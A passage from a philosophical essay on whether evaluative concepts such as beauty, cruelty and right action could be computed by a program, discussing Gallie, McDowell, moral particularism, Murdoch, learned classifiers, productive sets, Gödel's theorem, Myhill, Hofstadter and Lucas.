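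Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain how such a dispute could continue indefinitely without anyone being confused. He imagined teams playing a game like skittles, in which the champions are whoever plays best. There are no points, judges or seasons. Every bowler needs some speed, direction, height and spin, but one team stakes everything on speed while the others concentrate on something else. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to win over everyone else. Gallie set out five conditions for an essentially contested concept, which "champions" meets:

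1. People use the concept to credit someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement is "open": it may change considerably as circumstances change, in ways that nobody can prescribe or predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

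Gallie's main examples outside sport were art, democracy and the Christian tradition. He argued that supporters who mean fast bowling by "champions" and supporters who mean straight bowling are still arguing about one thing if all the teams developed their styles by imitating the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose way of playing they all accept as the way to play. The photography society's exemplar might be a portrait by its founder that all its members admire. Some prize it for its light and others for its candour, and each group thinks it is carrying on the founder's work.

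Gallie's fourth condition is not enough to make a concept open-ended. Nobody in 1850 could have predicted how today's chess champions play, but checkmate still wins the game. For "champions" to be open-ended, changing circumstances must alter what counts as playing best, not just how well the teams play. Gallie also wrote that arguments sustain such disputes but cannot resolve them. That is not enough either, because people could argue forever about a correct ranking that nobody could prove.

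### Is "beautiful" open in a different way from "gold"?

Weitz thought that empirical and normative concepts are both open, so his argument gives no special reason to think that value can't be computed. "Gold" has an open texture, but jewellers can still test rings with a machine because they don't come across the strange radioactive samples that would make it unclear whether the word applies. Judges of an art prize face unsettled cases more often, because ambitious artists try to make things that nobody has seen before, but this is only a difference in frequency.

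Gallie suspected that there was also a difference in kind. If several ways of classifying some facts are equally good, it is absurd to insist on one of them without a special reason based on evidence or method. It is not absurd to insist on one way of classifying achievements, because people use the classification to persuade one another what to admire. Gallie doubted that any purely factual concept meets his second, third and fourth conditions, but he did not claim to have proved this.

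"Species" may be a counterexample. Biologists have long argued over whether interbreeding, ancestry or bodily form matters most, and newly discovered organisms keep raising unexpected problems. However, they can use one concept of species for birds and another for bacteria, and go on with their research. The photography society cannot end its dispute by defining "best for light" and "best for candour", because it has one prize and must still choose which kind of excellence to reward. In 2006, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Many people disliked the decision, but it did not involve judging what Pluto deserved.

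Kant's account of taste helps explain this difference. A juror who calls a photograph beautiful claims that others ought to agree, but a ruling about the word "beautiful" gives them no reason to agree. They can still ask whether the photograph merits admiration, as with Chang's coin toss.

But if that question has a correct answer, "beautiful" was not open-ended in this case. The jurors were trying to find that answer, and a program might have found it too. If the question has no correct answer, it is hard to see how one decision could be better than another, and extending "beautiful" seems as arbitrary as extending "gold". Anyone who thinks evaluative concepts are open in a special way therefore has to explain how good reasons for a verdict can fail to make it correct. Perhaps the reasons limit the choice without determining it. The founder's portrait might be a reason not to give the prize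 to a lazy imitation, yet leave the jurors free to reward either light or candour. A program could then be wrong to choose the imitation, but neither right nor wrong in choosing between the other two.

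## Right action: whether moral knowledge can be written as rules

In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) made a claim about right action much like Sibley's about delicate vases. He held that a good person's knowledge of how to live is not codifiable, meaning that nobody can state it as a finite set of rules that someone without moral sensitivity could apply. If he is right, no handbook could tell such a reader, for every version of Ann's story, whether she should keep her promise, though whether a program could is a separate question.

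### What a kind person knows

McDowell starts with kindness. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it because she notices that it does, so he describes kindness as a sensitivity, something like a power of perception. Sometimes a plan would upset one person but another has a right that it go ahead, and the right may matter more. The kind person has to recognise this, so her kindness depends on a sense of fairness and isn't just a tendency to spare people's feelings. McDowell argues that all the virtues depend on one another in this way, since any two may bear on the same situation. In his view they are a single complex ability to tell what a situation requires.

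McDowell rejects the view that such a person's knowledge is a set of general premises from which she deduces her verdicts. One premise might be "Keep your promises unless a close relative is ill." Ann has promised to help her friend move house, but her father is ill, so she may stay at home. From these premises, anyone who can follow an argument could reach the same verdict.

But the rule gives the wrong answer if her father only has a cold and her friend is moving to escape a violent husband. We could keep adding exceptions, but McDowell agrees with Aristotle that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. However subtle the code, he thinks, its author would eventually meet a case where following it mechanically seemed wrong. This could happen without her changing her mind, because no formula had ever captured what she thought.

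On McDowell's account, a good person's knowledge shows in the facts she sees as important. For example, two people may both know that there is a pleasant party tonight and that a friend is in trouble and would welcome company. For one of them, the friend's trouble stands out as the reason to act. McDowell adds that if she is virtuous, this reason "silences" the attraction of the party rather than outweighing it, so the party gives her no reason to go tonight. A program could represent silencing by setting the party's weight to zero, but it is difficult to know when to do so.

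### Adding two

If a judge cannot state her rule, we may doubt that she applies the same standard from case to case. McDowell thinks this doubt comes from a prejudice about what consistency requires, and he uses an example of Wittgenstein's against it. A pupil told to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both our understanding of the instruction and his. Asking him earlier what he was doing would not have helped, because he would have answered that he was adding 2 each time, and he might understand those words as oddly as he understood the instruction.

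What a normal pupil has written and said so far is our evidence for expecting 1002. We tend to imagine that the pupil also has a mental mechanism that already contains all the later steps, but our only evidence for it is that same writing and speech. McDowell thinks our confidence about what the pupil will write next is justified, but that it rests on people finding the same things similar. The philosopher Stanley Cavell traced this agreement to shared interests, feelings and ways of responding.

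Arithmetic, then, still depends on shared responses even when its rule is stated as a formula. McDowell concludes that moral judges can be consistent without a formula. When they disagree about a hard case, one of them may run out of arguments and say, "But don't you see?" According to the prejudice, either she could in principle spell out a rule that proves her right, or there is no correct answer and she is only deciding what to say. McDowell thinks there may be a correct answer that people can learn to see, even if nobody can prove it.

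This argument removes an objection to the view that moral knowledge can't be written as rules, but it gives no evidence for that view. It applies equally to adding 2, which people can state as a rule and a program can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) makes the related point that Kant's followers "could sleep easily" if Wittgenstein's argument threatened Kant's supreme moral principle only as much as it threatens a basic rule of logic.

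McDowell's case against codes therefore depends on his observation that they keep failing. This is good evidence that nobody will write a correct moral code short enough to learn, but much weaker evidence against rules too long or too strange for anyone to write. Good people rarely consult rules, but their moral knowledge could still consist of them, just as native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar consists of rules they could not state.

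### When a promise is no reason to keep it

Someone could agree with McDowell that no code gives final verdicts and still think that each consideration always counts in the same direction. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held this view in 1930. He thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, although gratitude or preventing harm may count for more, and that no formula determines when they do.

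Jonathan Dancy denies even this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists like Dancy hold a view called holism about reasons, on which a feature may be a reason for an act in one case, no reason in another and a reason against it in a third. Generalists hold that moral thought depends on principles.

Holism is more than the claim that new facts can reverse a verdict. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), an essay that Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith first published in 2000, begins with an act that breaks a promise. We judge the act wrong, then right when we learn that it was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Fixed weights can produce these reversals. If breaking the promise counts −1, the life saved +10 and the later deaths −50, the total goes from −1 to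 +9 to −41, though the weight of the broken promise never changes.

Dancy needs cases in which a promise gives no reason to keep it, or gives a reason to break it. One of the Encyclopedia's examples is a person who has promised not to keep her next three promises. Her next promise may then be a reason not to do what she promised. But Ross could answer that each promise still gives her a reason to keep it, and that these reasons conflict. A promise made under threat is a better example, because it seems to give no reason at all, rather than an outweighed one.

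The clearest case of reversal comes from outside ethics. If an apple looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the apple is blue.

A generalist can repair the principle about promises by adding conditions. The reason to do something might be that one freely promised to do it and that it is not immoral. Dancy replies that this confuses a reason with the conditions that enable it to be one. Nobody threatened Ann when she made her promise, but that isn't itself a reason to carry boxes on Saturday. Dancy also sees no obvious point at which the list of conditions would end.

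The distinction between a reason and an enabling condition may matter a great deal in explaining why an act is right, but a program that only has to give the correct verdict can ignore it. Such a program can also handle reversals, for example by judging the apple's colour with the rule "believe what you see, or the opposite if you have taken the drug". Generalists likewise argue that moral reasons may vary with context in a way that rules can describe. On one reading of Kant, for instance, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise not at all.

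An endless supply of exceptions would be a more serious obstacle. Richard Holton has described a form of particularism in which every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. A program might still be possible, because a finite rule might generate the principles one after another, just as it might generate an endless list of dimensions.

The philosopher Selim Berker argues that particularists are committed to the stronger claim that the function from the reasons in a case to the overall verdict has no finite expression. If they are right, no program could compute the verdict from the reasons, because a program is a finite expression. But Berker argues that the stronger claim leaves particularists unable to explain what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything. The examples of threats and drugs don't establish the claim,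 because each involves a single exception that a sentence can describe.

### The mother-in-law

A verdict also depends on how someone describes the case. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch illustrated this in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), which McDowell cites. A woman believes her son has married beneath him. Her daughter-in-law is good-hearted but strikes her as common, noisy and tiresomely childish. She hides these opinions and always behaves perfectly towards the girl. Murdoch then imagines that the young couple emigrate, or that the girl dies, so the mother-in-law has nothing new to observe.

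Over time, the mother-in-law admits to herself that she is snobbish and jealous, and she reconsiders the girl. She comes to see her as unaffected instead of common, high-spirited instead of noisy, and youthful instead of childish. Murdoch's point is that she may now be seeing the girl more justly, rather than deluding herself out of kindness, even though neither of them has behaved differently.

Suppose the mother-in-law had to describe the girl to a program that judged how the girl deserved to be treated. Her first answers would include "noisy" and "childish". Even the best possible rule would then give an unjust verdict, because those descriptions were already unjust. Sparks notes a similar problem with actions. One chess move may be a blunder, a kindness to a child or an attempt to hustle an opponent, depending on what the player knows and intends. A fuller record of the move could include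 the player's motives, but the mother-in-law already has all the facts about the girl that she will ever have.

To find out whether the mother-in-law's final judgment is computable, we would have to give the program something more neutral, such as recordings of the girl's conversation and laughter. The program would have to derive the description "high-spirited" from the sounds, so the attention that Murdoch describes would become part of the computation. In practice no recording is complete, because someone has to choose what to record. They might well leave out the mother-in-law's jealousy, which explains why her first description was unfair.

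The example is therefore a strong objection to programs that work from a short list of features chosen in advance. But if the second description is the just one, it was already just when the girl lived nearby, so there was a definite correct verdict that the mother-in-law missed. A program that started from the recordings might have found it.

### A pattern to be learned

Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that particularism makes it hard to explain how anyone learns moral words. Children hear "right" and "cruel" applied to a limited number of acts, then apply the words to new acts and mostly agree with other speakers. If the acts that people call cruel had nothing in common in descriptive terms, these examples wouldn't help children judge new acts. So, they argue, there must be a pattern in the descriptive facts that learners have picked up.

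An invented word illustrates the step about guidance. Someone tosses a coin for each of 120 acts and calls an act "blick" if its coin lands heads. A learner who has studied 100 of the acts has an even chance of classifying each of the other 20 correctly, and about one chance in a million of getting all 20 right. People are far more accurate than this when they apply "cruel" to new acts. They couldn't do so by detecting cruelty separately from an act's other features, because two acts can't differ in cruelty alone, and people find out that an act is cruel by learning what happened.

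McDowell was also struck by how little teaching pupils need. He thought a hidden formula would make this harder to explain, because a pupil would have to guess the whole formula from a few examples. He preferred to say that teaching makes pupils sensitive to new kinds of similarity, and that it can do so because they share a common human nature. This is a good reply to the view that pupils learn a formula. But pupils can become sensitive to similarities only if the similarities exist, which is most of what the pattern argument needs.

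Dancy compares learning moral concepts to learning the word "and". English speakers understand it in "two and two make four", in "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and in a parent's "And what do you think you are doing?" He denies that these uses share a core meaning. Speakers know a range of uses and can cope with new ones. Similarly, people learn from experience of cruelty what might matter in a new case, but not what must matter. However, if the range were entirely haphazard, knowing some of it would not help with the rest. Dancy's account therefore seems to allow a pattern, as long as the pattern can be complicated and have nothing common to every case.

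The argument applies only where people succeed in making moral judgments. Nearly everyone agrees that it is cruel to torment a child for fun, so there is a pattern in cases like that. Where careful people keep disagreeing, there is no agreed success to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of generalism regard moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in entirely new circumstances. The pattern may continue in those circumstances without people being able to follow it, or it may end.

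### Seen only from within

A defender of McDowell can accept that there is a pattern but claim that only people who share the evaluative outlook can see it. McDowell says we understand a virtuous person's way of seeing situations "essentially from within". Philosophers sympathetic to this idea call evaluative concepts "shapeless", meaning the things such a concept applies to form no group recognisable in descriptive terms.

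This claim has a weak and a strong version, which weeds can illustrate. Dandelions, nettles and bindweed are not closely related, and a botanist with no interest in gardens would have no reason to group them together. The weak version is that nothing in the meaning of "weed" specifies a descriptive property that all weeds share. Given a list of weeds, the botanist might still discover that most are vigorous plants that nobody sowed and that crowd out the ones people want. The strong version is that there is no such unity to discover. As the Encyclopedia points out, only the strong version excludes a descriptive principle, and establishing it would require examining the cases as well as reflecting on concepts.

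The botanist's description of weeds mentions what gardeners want, but the botanist can report this fact about gardeners without wanting the same things. Similarly, the pattern in cruel acts may involve human concerns and still be recognizable to some who lack them. McDowell allows in a note that a person can appreciate a way of thinking from outside if it is close enough to their own.

The reply is stronger as a claim about how anyone could find the pattern. An outsider might have a list of a thousand acts that good people call cruel and a thousand that they don't. Countless functions fit the list perfectly but classify the next act differently, just as both "add 2" and the odd pupil's rule fit the numbers up to 1000. People who share the outlook classify new acts in the same way because they find the same acts similar. The list alone gives an outsider no reason to choose their way of classifying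 over the others.

A program that learns from examples faces the same problem. Its design must favour some ways of extending the examples over others before it sees any of them, and it will judge new cases as good people do only if that choice suits the task. Perhaps nobody could design or recognise the right program without sharing good people's moral outlook. But one of the countless functions that fit the examples may still be both correct and computable.

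### Programs without statable rules

People can read handwriting, but nobody has managed to put into words how they do it. A 7 may have a bar through its stem or a curl at its tip, and some people's 7s look like other people's 1s. Yet programs have recognised handwritten digits since the last century.

A simple program for recognizing digits takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers. It multiplies each number by an adjustable weight and adds up the results, and it does this a hundred times with different weights. It replaces any negative total with zero, then combines the totals in ten more weighted sums, one for each digit. The program's answer is the digit with the highest sum. Including a constant added to each sum, the program has 79,510 adjustable numbers.

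These numbers start out random, and nobody sets them by thinking about the shape of a 7. Instead, an engineer runs the program on an image with a known answer, and a standard procedure shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions with tens of thousands of images, a program like this, called a learned classifier, identifies about 98 per cent of new digits correctly.

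A clerk who had never seen our numerals could do the 79,400 multiplications on paper and write down "7" without knowing what it meant. The numbers therefore codify the skill in a broad sense, since there are finitely many of them and the clerk doesn't need to be able to read. But no single step gives a reason to call the figure a 7, and no one could have written the numbers down just from knowing how to read. McDowell has a narrower kind of codification in mind, whose rules are general principles that people could state and use as premises in an argument about what to do.

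If "codifiable" means that people can state it as principles, morality could be uncodifiable but still computable, because a learned classifier can compute what nobody can state as principles. In the broader sense, where every finite program counts as a code, anything uncodifiable is also uncomputable. Moral codes have repeatedly failed, but people wrote all of them in words, so their failure gives little reason to think that morality is uncodifiable in this broader sense.

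Particularists might be right about principles even if some program gave the correct verdict in every case. Both sides agree that a giant function from all the facts of a case to a moral verdict would not count as a moral principle, partly because it would include irrelevant facts and explain nothing. McDowell does not deny that there are mechanisms behind people's judgments, and he accepts that a physiological one might give us good scientific grounds to expect that a pupil will write 1002. He objects to a psychological mechanism that supposedly contains the rule.

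McDowell refers to "the absence of a decision procedure" in ethics. In logic, that phrase would mean that ethics is undecidable. Neither the failure of moral codes nor the argument about adding 2 establishes undecidability, because neither rules out programs that nobody could write by hand or understand.

However, the handwriting example doesn't show that a program for right action exists. The people who wrote the digits knew which ones they meant, so an engineer can check the program's answers. There is no such answer key for right action, and a system trained on moral verdicts has only the verdicts people have given.

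### New forms of cruelty

In 1829, reformers in Philadelphia opened a prison where each inmate lived alone in a cell, with almost no human contact. Many of the reformers were devout and wanted to replace flogging and overcrowded jails with quiet reflection. Charles Dickens visited the prison in 1842 and called the system cruel. He accepted that its designers meant well but believed they did not understand what they were doing to the prisoners' minds.

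On one reading, "cruel" had always covered solitary confinement, and Dickens discovered this. On the other, people had used the word mainly for physical torment and for pleasure in others' pain, and the concept grew when critics applied it to a regime without blows or malice. McDowell notes that no sharp line separates realising what one's view of life already required from changing that view. Murdoch thought that a person's idea of courage is different at forty from what it was at twenty. She described the change as a deepening, which suggests discovery, or at least as an alteration and a complication, which might be growth.

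People's later statements are weak evidence for either reading. Those who now call solitary confinement cruel will usually add that it was always cruel, but they would say this even if the concept of cruelty had expanded, because they are applying today's concept to the past. Similarly, an astronomer who accepts the 2006 definition of a planet can say that Pluto never was one, although astronomers who called it a planet in 1990 were using the word correctly.

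A more useful question is what earlier speakers would have accepted by their own standards. Dickens's remark suggests that the Philadelphia reformers might have condemned the system as cruel if they had seen prisoners lose their minds. If so, that would favour discovery, because the reformers would have lacked a fact about the prisoners rather than a new sense of "cruel".

In other cases, ignorance of the facts is a less likely explanation. When Parliament banned bull-baiting in 1835, supporters of the sport already knew that dogs' teeth hurt a bull. On the discovery reading, they had failed to attend properly to what they knew, as Murdoch's mother-in-law had. Earlier uses of the word "cruelty" can help test this reading. In a 1580 essay on cruelty, Michel de Montaigne described his distress at the cries of a hare caught by his dogs. His readers could understand why the hare belonged in the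 essay, so the concept probably already included animal victims. Sparks believes that people today still treat animals horrifically, and future historians could look for the same kind of evidence about us.

Growth becomes more plausible when equally careful and well-informed communities extend a word in different directions. One community may call it cruel to end a friendship by not answering messages, while another calls it rude but not cruel. If they agree on how much it hurts, and neither can point to anything in its earlier use of "cruel" that the other has overlooked, there may have been nothing to discover. This evidence is not conclusive, because one community may have made a mistake that neither can detect. If they later came to agree without pressuring each other, that would be some evidence for discovery, although shared human psychology could also lead them to extend the concept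 in the same way.

A program can sometimes compute in advance what a growing concept will cover. If the old concept and the facts determine which new cases "cruel" will cover, a program could already apply the rule for extending it, and it would be hard to say how this differed from discovering what the concept already covered. The concept is open-ended only if some extensions to new cases remain undetermined, as Waismann thought they were for "gold".

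The two readings also differ on what is wrong with an old program. Suppose a program from 1829 had full information about the prisoners and still printed "not cruel". On the discovery reading, it was wrong from the start. On the growth reading, it may have been right about the concept people had then, and later users would need a different program. Sparks warns that machines trained to predict people's moral judgments risk "calcifying moral thought", because they would imitate imperfect people at a particular time and place. Such a machine would preserve the mistakes of the people it imitated, on the discovery reading, or a concept that people had since outgrown, on the growth reading.

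## What computability theory can and cannot show about value

People who think no program can capture everything that counts as "cruel" or "beautiful" might hope to prove it with logic. Logicians call a set productive if a program can take any computer-generated list of its members and produce a member that the list misses. Several writers have suggested that beautiful things, or even capital As, form a productive set.

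### A list that always misses something

Let N be the set of programs that never halt when run on their own text. A program can list everything outside N, but no program can list N, because with both lists a program could determine whether any given program halts on its own text, which is impossible.

A program can still list part of N. Suppose L prints every program whose first instruction is "go back to this instruction". None of these programs gets past its first line, so everything L prints belongs to N. To find a member that L misses, we write a new program, e:

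1. Take any text as input.
2. Run L and compare each item it prints with the input.
3. Halt if L prints the input. Otherwise run forever.

If e halted on its own text, L would have printed e. But L prints only programs that never halt on their own text, so e never halts on its own text and is therefore a member of N. Because e never halts on its own text, L never prints e, so L misses a member of N.

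The argument uses only the fact that everything L prints belongs to N. If we replace L with any other program that prints only members of N, the same three lines produce a member that the new program misses. A program can make this replacement, so N is productive.

We could repair L by making it print e first, but the repaired L gives us a new e, which the new list misses. We could write a program that repeats the repair forever and prints all the results. That is still a single program, so the three lines apply to it too.

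The method can fail if the list contains errors. For example, if L printed every program, e would find its own text on the list and halt, so it would not belong to N. The method is therefore reliable only if L makes no errors, and no program can check this for every L.

A set can be impossible for any program to list and still not be productive. Call a string of digits incompressible if no program shorter than the string prints it. Suppose a program could print new incompressible strings forever without error. A slightly longer program could run it, wait for a string much longer than either program, print that string and stop. This second program would be shorter than the string it prints, so the string would not be incompressible. Any error-free list of incompressible strings that a program prints must therefore be finite. If the set were productive, a program could start with an empty list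 and keep adding missing members forever, which we have just ruled out.

Someone who wants to show that beauty is productive must therefore do more than show that no program can list all beautiful works.

### Gödel's theorem and the ordinals

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. We can use the set N to reach his result quickly. We can number programs and describe their steps as operations on numbers, so arithmetic can express the claim that a given program never halts on its own text. Let L search through all the proofs in such a system and print a program whenever it finds a proof that the program never halts on its own text. We then build e from L as before.

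If e halted on its own text, L would have printed e, so the system would prove that e never halts. But the system could also prove that e does halt, by writing out each step of its finite run, so it would contradict itself. If the system is consistent, e never halts on its own text and the system cannot prove it. We can add this truth as an axiom, but the enlarged system will have an unprovable truth of its own. The truths of arithmetic are therefore productive too.

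The philosopher Michael Dummett described a similar pattern in concepts that he called indefinitely extensible. We can use any definite totality of things that fall under such a concept to specify another thing that falls under it. The standard example is the concept of an ordinal, a number that marks a position in a finite or infinite sequence. The first infinite ordinal comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and there is always another ordinal after any definite collection of ordinals. Dummett concluded that the ordinals do not form a definite totality.

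The case of the ordinals is closer than Turing's result to the claim that a concept's extension is not fixed. For any definite collection of ordinals, there are ordinals outside it, whether or not a program lists the collection. In Turing's case, N is a definite set and only our lists of it are incomplete.

An indefinitely extensible concept need not have open texture. Nobody has to decide whether the next ordinal is an ordinal, because the meaning of the word already settles it. The directors who argued over *Fountain*, by contrast, had the object in front of them and disagreed about whether it counted as art.

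### Myhill's three kinds of idea

In *Some Philosophical Implications of Mathematical Logic* (1952), the logician John Myhill applied these results to ideas outside mathematics. He called an idea effective if a mechanical test can decide whether any given thing is an instance of it, as with "prime number", and constructive if a mechanical procedure can at least list all and only its instances, as with "equation with a whole-number solution". An idea is prospective if neither is possible, and Myhill put beauty in this class. If he was right, no school of art has a recipe that yields every beautiful work and nothing ugly.

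Myhill also warned against the common misreading that a problem nobody can solve mechanically has no correct yes-or-no answer. He pointed out that Gödel and Alonzo Church originally proved their results for systems in which "p or not p" is provable for every statement p. An idea can therefore be prospective even if everything definitely does or does not fall under it.

The mathematician Václav Beneš challenged Myhill the next year in a three-page note, *On some alleged philosophical implications of mathematical logic* (1953), and Myhill replied in 1954. Anyone who defends Myhill has to explain how theorems about sets of numbers apply to paintings and poems, since we have no proof that every list of paintings or poems is incomplete.

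### Every possible letter A

Thirty years later the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a similar suggestion about the alphabet. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written Metafont, a program that draws letters according to adjustable settings, such as the thickness of a stroke. Knuth printed Psalm 23 with 28 gradually changing settings, so that it began in an old-fashioned typeface and ended in a modern one.

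Hofstadter (1982), in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, replied that no machine of this kind could draw every possible letter A and nothing else. He suggested that chairs, waltzes and letter As each form a productive set, but called this "not a mathematically provable fact but a metaphor".

He used the typeface Shatter as an example. Its letters are those of Helvetica, a plain modern typeface, broken into pieces. Nobody choosing settings for Helvetica would have thought to include one for breakage. A programmer who has seen Shatter can add the setting, but designers will then invent variations that the new program can't draw. Some settings also make no sense for some letters. A program may require a width for an A's crossbar, but some As have no crossbar and others have several.

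These examples show that a fixed set of geometrical settings will probably leave out some As. But a program doesn't have to work with settings. Hofstadter points out that it is easy to write a program that prints every possible A, because it can print every pattern of black and white dots on grids of every size. The difficulty is throwing out the patterns that aren't As, such as Ks, frogs and grandmothers. Hofstadter calls this very hard, but if As form a productive set, it must be impossible. A program that recognised As correctly could filter this output into a complete list of As, including those in typefaces that nobody has designed yet, and no program can produce such a list for a productive set.

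So the fact that nobody could have foreseen Shatter doesn't show that value is uncomputable. People often feel that they can't anticipate the next good typeface or beautiful song but will know it when they see or hear it. If their ability to recognise it is computable, a program could list every instance they would recognise, although it might take far too long to reach any interesting ones.

Today's handwriting recognition programs do not settle whether perfect recognition is possible. The digit classifier in the previous section gets about 2 per cent of new digits wrong, and it names a digit even when shown a frog. But Hofstadter's own theory of letters suggests that a program could recognise them. He thinks that an A consists of "roles", such as the crossbar, which different shapes can fill. Each role has a set of tests, and a shape fills the role well if it scores above a threshold. If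 the tests and the rules for combining the roles are fixed and computable, then As form a decidable set. To maintain that the set is productive, he would have to say that the tests change in ways that no program could generate.

Hofstadter expected someone to object that the truths of arithmetic are eternal while the category of As is subjective and changing. He answered that mathematical truth has no fixed boundaries either, since mathematicians disagree about statements that the standard systems can't settle, such as the axiom of choice. But even if he is right about that axiom, productivity isn't what makes the boundary unfixed. The program e definitely runs forever, although the system we built it from can't prove this. A borderline A, by contrast, is a pattern for which neither verdict is correct, and Myhill warned us not to infer from unsolvability that such cases exist.

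The journal that published Hofstadter's article reprinted it in 2026. Zender's accompanying editorial, *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve* (2026), praises the article for showing how machines "are limited by being… machines". But Hofstadter wrote that no finite entity, living or not, could produce all possible As and nothing else, so if he is right, the limit applies to human designers too.

### What a proof about beauty would need

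To prove that beautiful works form a productive set, one would need three things:

1. A way to represent each work as a finite text, with no limit on the number of possible works. Photographs of a fixed size would not do, because there are only finitely many of them, but poems of any length would.
2. A definite extension, so that each possible work either is or is not beautiful.
3. A program, which we can call the extender, that takes any program listing only beautiful works and produces a beautiful work that the list misses.

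The representation must also include everything that beauty depends on. If an original can be more beautiful than a perfect forgery, for example, the text has to describe the work's history as well as its appearance.

The second condition means that the proof does not apply to a concept that is still being extended. Many people would like to apply it to "beautiful" in this sense, since they think artists extend the concept when they create new styles. But if nothing yet settles whether a new kind of poem is beautiful, the poem is not a beautiful work that the list has missed. One might reply that the concept is definite at any given time and grows later. Each stage could then have a productive set of its own, but the theorem would describe works that were already beautiful at that stage, just as e belonged to N before anyone wrote it down. It would not describe how the concept grows from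 one stage to the next.

The third condition raises another problem because the extender is itself a program. Suppose we give it a program that lists nothing. The empty list contains no ugly works, so the extender has to produce a beautiful work. We add that work to the list, run the extender again, and get a second beautiful work. A machine could continue like this forever. If we gave the extender a program that listed all the beautiful poems in some established style, it would write a beautiful poem outside that style.

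Many people who say that beauty can't be computed mean that no machine could take this step beyond an established style. If beauty were productive, a machine could take the step every time, but it could never complete the list. It would still need a guarantee that its starting list contained nothing ugly. Perhaps a human critic could give this guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that people are better at it than programs.

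One could drop the third condition and claim only that no program lists all beautiful works. That would avoid the awkward result, but it would also remove the method for finding a missing work, which proves that the list is incomplete, so the claim would need another proof.

### Can people go beyond every program?

Some philosophers think people do have an advantage over every program. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a paper he read in Oxford in 1959, J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves that the mind is not a machine. Any machine follows definite rules, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system. If the system is consistent, there is a true sentence the machine can't produce. But we can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind.

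Lucas considered the objection that finding the sentence is a standard procedure, which a machine could also carry out. He agreed that we could build a machine that keeps adding such sentences to what it accepts as true. But it would be a new machine with new rules, he argued, and there would be another truth that those rules couldn't prove. Alan Turing had objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to name a particular machine that matches the mind, and he then has to find something it can't do.

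The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. The system can usually prove this conditional itself. To assert the sentence, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent. He may well know this for a simple system. But suppose someone hands him millions of lines of code that supposedly describe his own mind. He can construct the sentence mechanically, as a machine could. To know that it is true, he would need to know that the code never leads to a contradiction, and people often contradict themselves.

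The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." The rest of us can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. This hardly shows that our minds are of a different kind from his. In *Understanding, Expression and Unwelcome Logic*, Holub (2020) says that logicians unanimously reject the argument that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism.

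Keller (2025) makes a similar argument in *Creativistic Philosophy*, proposing as a hypothesis that people can break out of any algorithm. According to Keller, an algorithm can't refer to itself as a whole, so only someone outside it can find what it misses. But programs can obtain and use their own text, as programs that print copies of themselves do. A program that lists members of N can therefore construct its own e. It can't add e to its list, because e would then find its own text there and halt, and the list would contain an error. A different program can list e without error.

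Keller also suggests, as evidence for his hypothesis, that attempts to turn the humanities and social sciences into exact sciences have failed or only partly succeeded. But a system can be hard to describe exactly just because it is complicated. Weather forecasts are also inexact, and few people would conclude from this that no algorithm can describe the weather.

An artist could make a claim like Lucas's about beauty: "Show me any program that lists beautiful works, and I will make a beautiful work that it misses." If beauty is productive and the program lists nothing ugly, such a work exists. But a machine could make it too, and for a very long program, the artist may be no better than the machine at checking that it lists nothing ugly.

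### When the facts are undecidable

Productivity is also an unlikely feature of beauty because of a result Myhill proved in 1955. If the set of beautiful works were productive, a program could translate every program p into a work that is beautiful exactly when p is in N, meaning that p never halts on its own text.

To do this, we write a listing program that runs p on p's own text without printing anything. If p halts, the listing program gives its own text to the extender, prints the work w that the extender produces, and stops.

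- If p never halts, the list stays empty. It contains nothing ugly, so the extender's output w must be beautiful.
- If p halts, the list contains w and nothing else. If w were beautiful, the list would contain only beautiful works, and the extender would have to produce a work that is not on it. But w is on it, so w is not beautiful.

Arithmetic has an obvious translation of this kind. We turn each program p into the sentence "p never halts on its own text", which is true exactly when p never halts on that input. It is much harder to imagine how to turn every program into a sonnet that is beautiful exactly when the program never halts on its own text.

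Suppose an endless film shows a calm sea while a program p runs, and switches permanently to an advertisement if p halts. Suppose also that the film is beautiful if and only if the sea goes on forever. Then no program can decide, for every p, whether the film is beautiful. But anyone can tell the sea from the advertisement. The hard part is finding out whether the advertisement will ever appear, which isn't a question about beauty.

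A moral verdict can be undecidable in the same way, because it depends on an undecidable fact. In Englert and colleagues' railway story, the robot's difficulty was finding out what the software would do. The same difficulty can arise without a villain. Suppose a rich woman's will pays for a village clinic for as long as a certain computer keeps running, and the clinic must close when the computer halts. Suppose also that accepting the money would be good for the village if the clinic stays open forever, but bad if it ever closes, because the village would by then have lost its only other doctor. No program can give the correct verdict for every program that the woman might have installed.

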